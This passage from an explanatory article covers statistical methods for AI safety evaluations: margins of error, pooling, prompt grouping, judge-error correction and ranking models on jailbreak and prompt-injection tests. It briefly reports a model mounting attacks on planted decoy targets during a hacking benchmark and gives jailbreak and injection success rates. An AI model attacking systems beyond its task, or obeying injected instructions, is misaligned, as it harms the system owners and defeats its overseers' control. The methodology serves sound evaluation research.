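Averaging also cancels out effects that point in opposite directions. Suppose a scaffold raises model A's safe rate from 40% to 60% and lowers model B's from 60% to 40%. The average rate is 50% with or without the scaffold, so the scaffold's main effect explains 0% of the variation in whether individual responses are safe. The model-by-scaffold interaction explains only 4%, although the scaffold moves both models' rates by 20 points and reverses their order. In the real data, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

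Gringras then asked whether one composite safety score could rank models reliably. The analysis treated scaffolds and benchmarks as samples from larger populations and gave a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for the lasting differences between models and about 4.5 points for the error in a composite score. The largest component was the model-by-benchmark interaction. A planned test with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks is predicted to reach a reliability of only 0.51.

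The interval is so wide because the analysis rests on five models. Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro because it had no valid sycophancy results. The point estimate also varied with the data and method used. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0 on the data before any exclusions. The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and there is no strong reason to expect a model that does well on one to do well on the others. Each benchmark may measure its own subject well even if the composite has low reliability, but that low reliability is a good argument against averaging them.

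Scaffolds can also make rankings on a single benchmark less certain. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, using results for 17 models in six scaffolds. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between scaffolds, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

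### Partial pooling

A mixed model also gives better estimates for single templates, models or topics, because it lets each borrow information from the others. Suppose a template succeeds on 2 of 20 requests. Its own rate is 10%, but that rests on very little data. Statisticians could use the average of all the templates instead, which would ignore whatever is special about this one. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two on the log-odds scale:

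estimate = *w* × (the template's own log-odds) + (1 − *w*) × (the average log-odds), with *w* = τ² / (τ² + *v*),

where *v* is the sampling variance of the template's own result. With the average of 23% and the τ² of 0.70 from the five-template example, *w* is 0.56 and the estimate comes out at 15%. If the template had succeeded on 20 of 200 requests, *w* would be 0.93 and the estimate 10.7%.

This pulls the rate of the best of many tested templates back towards the rest, which counters its upward bias. But if one template really is exceptional and the evaluator has little data on it, the model understates the risk that a safety test is meant to find. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing more requests with any template that looks unusually strong, since *w* rises towards 1 as the data accumulate.

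Most of the work on partial pooling for AI evaluation is Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before any data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies such models to evaluations in which repeated responses are grouped within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within broader domains. Its software analyses logs from the evaluation tool Inspect AI. The paper recommends the method especially for expensive tests of agents, where there may be fewer than 20 results per evaluation and the usual normal approximation is unreliable. However, the analyst must choose the priors and check that the computation has worked.

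*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results instead of single ones. On a test of agents, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates and could show false differences between AI models.

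US government guidance is similar but does not require Bayesian methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalized linear mixed models, which include the crossed model above, and applies them to 22 AI models on three capability benchmarks. According to NIST, mixed models often give narrower intervals than the usual methods for performance on a wider population of questions, but they require stronger assumptions.

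Separating the sources of variation also shows whether inconsistency comes from differences between questions or between runs of the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the fallacy task, more of the variation was between runs of the same question and less was between questions. For jailbreaks with the same average success rate, an attacker gains more by retrying when results vary between runs of the same prompt.

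### Grouping similar prompts

Benchmarks often contain near-duplicate prompts, and a hundred prompts built around one weakness provide much less evidence than a hundred different ones. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026; revised from a version first posted in October 2025) proposes a model that finds the groups of related prompts itself.

1. A small language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
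2. The number of groups, S, is unknown. The prior spreads its probability widely around half the number of prompts.
3. The software draws a value of S from the prior and merges the most similar prompts until S groups remain.
4. All prompts in a group share one success rate. The prior for that rate is flat between 0 and 100%, so after *s* successes and *f* failures the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*.
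5. The software repeats this 10,000 times and gives each draw a weight according to how well its grouping explains the results. Groupings that put prompts with very different success rates together get little weight.
6. For each draw, the overall success rate is the plain average of the group rates. The weighted draws form the posterior for that rate.

Averaging over groups of similar prompts, rather than over individual prompts, can change the ASR a great deal. Suppose an attack always succeeds on eight near-identical prompts and always fails on two unrelated ones. The ordinary ASR is 80%, but if the eight similar prompts count as one group and the other two as one group each, the average is about a third. Both numbers are correct, but they estimate different quantities, because the ordinary ASR averages over the prompts that somebody happened to write and the grouped one averages over types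 of prompt.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested their statistical model on four sets of attacks from the Garak scanner, including one that hides instructions in a translation task. They sent each prompt 25 times to two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Compared with methods that ignore how prompts are grouped, the statistical model reduced the average error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

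On one set of attacks, the grouped model changed the comparison between Mamba and Pythia. The ordinary ASR was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, while the grouped model's estimates were 26% and 24%. When the researchers supplied groups made by hand, the order reversed, to 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia.

The intervals are harder to accept than the averages. For Pythia on this set, the ordinary interval runs from 13% to 28%, while the grouped model gives 24% with an interval that rounds to 24% at both ends. It is odd that the grouped model's interval is narrower when it finds fewer independent samples. The interval probably covers uncertainty about the success rates of these particular groups, which 25 runs per prompt estimate precisely, but leaves out the chance that a new test would contain different groups. Llewellyn and colleagues also tested only two small models released by 2024, on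 software-security weaknesses instead of requests for harmful information. Grouping seems weaker in the HarmBench jailbreak requests than in the Garak sets, so the correction may be smaller for HarmBench.

### Choosing which prompt to run next

Another Bayesian model saves money on repeated runs by doing them where they are most informative. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a Beta distribution for each prompt's rate, such as the chance that a model refuses it, and updates that distribution after every response, without pooling across prompts. The goal is to estimate how many prompts have a rate above a chosen threshold, for example how many harmful requests the model refuses more than 95% of the time.

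For each prompt, the current Beta distribution gives a probability *q* that its rate is above the threshold. The expected number of such prompts is the sum of all the *q*s, and the variance of that number is the sum of *q*(1 − *q*). A prompt with a *q* near 0 or 1 adds almost nothing to the variance, and a prompt with a *q* of one half adds the most. The method then repeats three steps:

- For every prompt, it calculates how far *q*(1 − *q*) would fall on average if the model answered that prompt once more, allowing for both a refusal and an answer.
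- It sends the prompt with the largest expected fall.
- It updates that prompt's Beta distribution with the result.

The greedy version of the method uses the average of each Beta distribution in the first step. The other version, Thompson sampling, uses a random draw from each distribution, so it explores more. To reach the same accuracy as a baseline that sent every prompt equally often, the greedy version needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on two tests of agents and less than half as many on MT-Bench, where the task was to compare two models' answers.

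On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the method saved nothing for GPT-4o mini at a threshold of 95%. The model refused most of the requests nearly every time, but starting from a flat prior, an evaluator needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the true refusal rate exceeds 95%, and only 13 to be equally sure that it exceeds 80%. At the 95% threshold, nearly every prompt therefore stays uncertain for a long time, so sampling one is no more useful than sampling another. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the easy prompts were soon settled and the greedy version saved 54% to 84%.

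The same posterior gives a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was below 2% on at least one of the 100 requests. An average refusal rate would hide that request, and one failure in a single run would not show whether the model rarely or almost always fails to refuse it.

This use of reruns is consistent with Messing's results. Extra runs add almost nothing to the precision of an average over many requests, so an evaluator who only wants the average should spend the money on judges, templates or more requests. But only repeated runs can measure the rate for each request, which an evaluator needs to know which requests fail or how much an attacker gains by retrying. The rates Kher and colleagues measure also depend on their judge. If it wrongly passes or fails the same kind of response every time, their method will take fewer runs to reach a precise but wrong estimate.

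## How precisely a result should be reported

In the invented five-template example, an attack succeeded on 250 of 1,000 trials, or 25%. The margin to report with that figure depends on the claim. For a claim about new requests in the same five templates, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way. For a claim about the average over all templates of that kind, it is about 20 points either way. For a claim about one particular new template, the prediction interval runs from 2% to 79%.

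### Which variation a margin has to include

An evaluator can find the right margin by imagining that someone else repeats the test and asking what would differ the second time.

| Claim | What differs in a repeat | What the interval has to include |
|---|---|---|
| The rate in this exact setup, on these requests | The model's random draws | Rerun noise |
| The rate on other requests of the same kind | Also the requests | Also the variance between requests |
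| The rate in other templates or scaffolds | Also the template or scaffold | Also the variance between templates or scaffolds |
| The rate that any competent judge would find | Also the judge | Also the variance between judges, after a check against human labels |
| The rate for the next model version | Whatever the developer changed | The variance between versions, which one or two versions cannot supply |

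Many published margins belong in the top row, but readers treat them as if they belonged in the second or third. Messing notes that OpenAI calculated intervals in its GPT-5 system card by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and warned that this method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test that gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the model to reach a concrete hacking goal. Anthropic now runs it eight times per model, partly for tighter error bars. The extra runs tighten the estimate for the tasks in the suite, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the rate on other hacking tasks.

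A margin of error can also be too wide for its claim. Messing's corrected intervals account for the variation that new judges would add, so when the target was the average verdict of one fixed panel, they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of 95%. A company that will always use the same judge to track its own models can leave out the variance between judges, as long as it says so.

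A margin of error for one model version does not show how much the result will change in the next. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of Anthropic's single-turn harmful requests, with a margin of error of 0.21 points. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on the same test, a drop almost 11 times that margin.

### The design effect

Trials that share a template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent trials. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect.

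Suppose that a single trial has variance σ², and that two trials in the same template have correlation *r*, known as the intraclass correlation. The sum of *m* trials in one template then has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the template's average:

variance = (σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*].

The part outside the brackets is the variance for independent trials, and the part inside is the design effect. Averaging over several templates divides the whole expression by the number of templates but doesn't change the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect.

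The intraclass correlation is the share of a single trial's variance that lies between templates. In the example, the five rates (10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%) have a variance of 0.025. About 0.001 of that is sampling error, which leaves 0.024 between templates. The variance of a trial within a template averages 0.168, so

*r* = 0.0242 / (0.0242 + 0.1683) ≈ 0.13

design effect = 1 + 199 × 0.1255 ≈ 26

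effective sample size = 1,000 / 26 ≈ 38.

The 1,000 trials give as much information about templates of this kind as 38 independent trials would. The standard error is 7.1 points instead of the 1.4 that the simple formula gives. With only five templates, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval for the average runs from about 5% to 45%.

| Design | Trials | Effective sample size | Standard error |
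|---|---|---|---|
| 5 templates, 200 requests each | 1,000 | 38 | 7.1 points |
| 5 templates, 400 requests each | 2,000 | 39 | 7.0 points |
| 10 templates, 100 requests each | 1,000 | 74 | 5.1 points |
| 20 templates, 50 requests each | 1,000 | 140 | 3.7 points |

Doubling the requests per template adds 1,000 trials but barely increases the effective sample size. With five templates, that size cannot exceed 5 / *r*, or about 40, however many requests the evaluator sends.

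The figure of 26 is rough, because five templates give a poor estimate of the variance between templates. The calculation also assumes that each template uses different requests. If the templates share requests, the evaluator needs a crossed model.

The formula also applies to reruns. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 inside ChemToolAgent three times, and a few requests produced all the harmful answers. The design effect is about 2.5, so the 150 responses give about as much information as 60 independent ones.

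### Dividing a fixed budget

More templates are better than more requests per template, but a good template costs more than one extra request, because somebody has to write it and check that it works as intended. If a new template costs *c* times as much as a single trial, the best number of requests per template is

*m* = √( *c* × (1 − *r*) / *r* ).

Suppose each trial uses one unit of the budget and each template uses 100. With *r* at 0.1255, the formula gives about 26 requests per template. The original design of five templates with 200 requests each uses 5 × (100 + 200) = 1,500 units. With the same budget, an evaluator could run 12 templates with 25 different requests each and get a standard error of 5.1 points from only 300 trials. Estimating *r* takes a small pilot, though a guess from a similar earlier test is usually good enough.

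Messing compared several ways of using a budget on MMLU, a general knowledge test with an answer key. Running every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on a 30-question pilot. Asking each question once in a single wording worked well until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. The pilot-based plan then added other wordings, and at the larger budgets its error was about half that of the single-wording approach.

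Adding more cases without adding judges or instruction wordings can even make the reported interval less trustworthy. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and a single wording of its instructions. They had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons per model, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. The larger sample had narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording, which differed from the average over all judges and wordings. In the safety and political-ideology data that Messing analysed, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so correct intervals would be two to three times as wide.

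### Intervals for small tests

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single-turn child-safety requests, plus or minus 0.15 points, which puts the upper end of the range at 100.05%. Some neighbouring cells give 100% with no margin. A range that exceeds 100% and a missing margin are both typical of the normal approximation, which treats the error as symmetrical and reduces it to zero when every trial has the same result.

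Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They drew true rates at random, simulated thousands of small tests for each sample size, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, were also too narrow.

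They recommend two alternatives that did well at every size. The first is the Wilson interval:

centre = ( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

half-width = *z* / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ) × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ),

where *p* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96. Its centre lies between the observed rate and 50%, and its half-width stays above zero even when *p* is zero. The other is the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, which gives almost the same answer.

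| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 10 of 50 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% | 10.0% to 33.7% |

Beyer and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider wider than necessary. The extra width is a minor drawback for a safety claim, and in these cases it is slight.

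The paper gives no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that size depends on the rate. Its title suggests a few hundred, but a rate near zero needs far more. None of these intervals accounts for prompts that share a template, so an evaluator with grouped data should first work out the effective sample size.

### What zero successes prove

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

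*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Zero successes in 50 trials therefore rule out rates above about 6%, and zero in 100 rule out rates above 3%. It takes about 300 clean trials to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. (The table's 7.1% is slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.)

The bound is weaker if the judge misses successful attacks. The judge that Timm and colleagues checked missed 23.6% of them, which would raise the bound to 3 / (0.764 × *n*), or about 3.9 / *n*.

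The bound also holds only for the conditions that the evaluator sampled. If an attack fails on all 1,000 trials, 200 in each of five templates, the bound is 0.3% for those templates. For other templates of the same kind, the sample size is only five, and by the same formula up to 45% of them could work. Anthropic's test of influence operations similarly generates 10 conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If a model behaved well in all 160 conversations, the bound on its failure rate would be below 2% for those scenarios, but up to 17% of similar scenarios could still produce a failure.

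In OpenAI's test on the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, GPT-6 Astra never attacked two decoy targets that OpenAI had planted in the surrounding infrastructure, while GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them 55.4% of the time. OpenAI cautioned that Astra's result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult tasks.

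### Comparing two models

Researchers who test two models on the same requests should compare the results request by request. Some requests are easy to get past any model, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one model's result on each request is subtracted from the other's.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 200 requests against model A and on 36 of the same 200 against model B. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a difference of 7 points with a margin of 8, which is inconclusive. Now suppose the attack broke only A on 20 requests, only B on 6, and both or neither on the rest. The requests with matching results say nothing about which model is weaker. The standard error of the paired difference is

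√( 20 + 6 − (20 − 6)²/200 ) / 200 = 2.5 points,

so the margin is about 5 points and the interval excludes zero. The paired analysis needs results for each request, which is a good reason for papers to publish them.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for tests of 15 to 100 cases in large simulations and built the best ones into a free program called evalstats. For paired yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements and two to the number of requests. In the example, the interval runs from 1.9 to 12.0 points. The matching test, McNemar's test with a "mid-p" correction, uses only the 26 disagreements. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 20 to 6, with splits of exactly that unevenness counted at half weight,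 which is about 0.6%.

When trials fall into groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. They start from the ordinary squared standard error and add a term for every pair of trials in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/*N*²) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)(*y*ⱼ − *ȳ*).

Here *N* is the number of trials, *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *ȳ* is the overall rate, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different trials in one group. The method works with groups of unequal size and needs no estimate of the intraclass correlation, but its margins are too small when there are few groups. In the five-template example it gives 6.3 points instead of the correct 7.1, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 makes the interval narrower still. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of small grouped tests, where only a Bayesian model with a term for the groups had the right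 coverage.

### Correcting a comparison for judge errors

When a grader scores two models, its errors on each affect the comparison and may not cancel out. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and found that some of the failures were due to the grader.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce a false difference between two models, because it may favour one of them in the cases where it disagrees with people. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases and compared two conditions that were equal. For scores on a five-point scale, the tests reported false differences most often when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. False differences were less common with yes-or-no verdicts, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced one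 about 37% of the time.

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the responses, and the evaluator uses the subset to estimate the judge's bias:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the labelled responses.

Suppose the judge marks 30% of 1,000 responses as successes. In a random sample of 50, the judge marks 16 as successes and people mark 12, because the judge counted 5 failures as successes and missed 1 success. Subtracting the judge's 8-point overcount in the sample (32% − 24%) from 30% gives a corrected rate of 22%. Its margin of error is about 10 points, compared with 12 points using the 50 human labels alone and 3 points if all 1,000 verdicts are assumed correct. The Rogan–Gladen formula also corrects for the judge's errors, but it relies on error rates that may come from another dataset, whereas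 this method uses labels from the test itself.

Arawjo's version also gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people. The gain is then equivalent to having

labels / ( 1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all responses) )

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between judge and people. With 50 labels, 1,000 responses and a ρ² of 0.4, that is about 81. Arawjo suggests a ρ² of at least 0.4, discarding the judge below 0.2, and collecting at least 30 labels per model, with 15 as an absolute minimum. Nobody should have used the labelled responses to tune the judge, and the correction is necessary however good the agreement looks.

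Thirty labels are too few for attacks that rarely succeed. At a 2% success rate, a random 30 responses will contain no real success more than half the time, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from them about the successes that the judge misses. The evaluator can label a larger share of the responses that the judge flagged and reweight them, but Arawjo's simulations of the corrected tests assume simple random sampling.

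### When to withhold a ranking

Small tests often cannot support a ranking. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets, using a small model and 120 tickets, and then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate a smaller test. Picking the prompt with the highest score chose a worse one 43% of the time. With 20 tickets, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% with 80 tickets. It reports bands of conditions that the data cannot separate, which is more informative than an ordered list or no result.

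*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes the simpler rule of naming no winner when two intervals overlap. This rule is strict, because when two equally wide 95% intervals just touch, the difference between the models is about 2.8 times its standard error, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The paper also gives a formula that assigns 95% confidence to a ranking at only 1.645 standard errors, so two models could be tied under one rule and ranked under the other. Using the interval for the paired difference avoids this conflict.

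Even a statistically clear difference may depend on the scoring rule. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports the attack success rate at each threshold for how many of five judges had to agree.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
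| 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

With 15,652 attempts per model, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 10% is about 0.34 points. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are therefore tied when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is clearly worse when four or five are required. Franco says this comparison should always appear with its voting rule.

### Matching the summary to the decision

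A developer who wants to know whether a model is improving needs the average rate on a fixed set of requests and templates, with a paired interval for the change since the last version.

Someone who wants to use a published rate in a new template or scaffold needs the prediction interval. If the test covered only one template, this interval cannot be calculated, and the report should say that the rate applies only to that template.

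For security, union coverage and the rate for the strongest template are better summaries than the average, and a report should state how many attempts and templates they are based on. OpenAI reports its tests with adaptive attackers as a curve over the number of attempts, *n*, and counts GPT-6 Astra as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. Readers can look up the result for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make, which a single percentage doesn't allow. The security company Gray Swan used a similar measure for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page are meant to redirect the model. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

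A worst-case figure needs an interval too. Resampling whole requests, with all their templates and retries, gives a reasonable interval for union coverage when there are a few hundred requests.

### What researchers recommend and where they disagree

| Source | Recommends | Advises against |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | Wilson or Bayesian intervals | Normal and bootstrap intervals on small tests |
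| Messing | A pilot, then several judges and wordings | Rerun-only intervals, a single judge or template |
| Arawjo | Human labels, with the judge's version, prompt and agreement | Significance tests on uncorrected judge scores |
| Hariri and colleagues | Bayesian intervals, with more runs until they are narrow enough | Ranking models by best-of-*K* rates |

Hariri and colleagues disagree with Messing most about reruns, which they treat as the main thing to spend money on and Messing treats as nearly the last. They disagree because they are estimating different things. Hariri and colleagues tested models on mathematics competitions with a few dozen problems and wanted the true rate on exactly those problems, so variation between reruns was the only source of uncertainty. Messing wants to generalise to other items. Messing's advice fits most claims made from jailbreak tests.

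Hariri and colleagues also object to best-of-*K* scores because model rankings based on them are unstable when there are few runs. That objection is fair for a capability leaderboard. In security, it is better to estimate the best-of-*K* rate from more runs or from a fitted model like that of Feng and colleagues.

Researchers agree less on the details. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons, but Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval controlled errors better in the worst cases and ran much faster. Arawjo's program reports nothing below 15 cases, whereas Bowyer and colleagues tested their intervals on samples as small as three. Messing's intervals use the multiplier 1.96 even when the variance between judges is estimated from three judges, for which the usual t-multiplier would be 4.3. On the Chatbot Arena data, these intervals contained the true value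 at least 95% of the time, but the true value was the average over the same three judges.

Budgets limit how much evaluators can measure. In the safety test, Messing found little further gain beyond about 1,000 calls to the judges. Those calls are cheap, but adaptive attacks and human labels are expensive. Franco abandoned one attack on Fable 5.1 after the credits ran out, and compared the three models using only the two attacks run on all three. When money is short, this is better than comparing totals from different attacks. Hariri and colleagues recommend that evaluators who add runs as they go stop when the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. Stopping as soon as one model pulls ahead would produce false winners.

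### Current practice

Developers have begun to publish margins of error. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its static jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, but the model's launch announcement gives refusal rates for cyber jailbreaks without a margin. OpenAI drew half the static test prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, so the results are direct evidence about whether the model's resistance transfers to a new attacker.

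Anthropic reports a ± margin with most of its rates. On single-turn harmful requests, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73) through the API without a system prompt and 99.53% (± 0.08) on the claude.ai website with a system prompt. The gap of almost 5 points is more than six times the larger margin. Readers learn more about what to expect from a deployed product by seeing both results than they would from a narrower margin on either one.

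Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo adds that draft guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST calls for confidence intervals and steps to reduce judge errors. Government tests can also be small. CAISI's set of malicious hacking requests for GLM-5.2 had 30 items, so even a model that refused all of them could have a true compliance rate of nearly 10% on similar requests.
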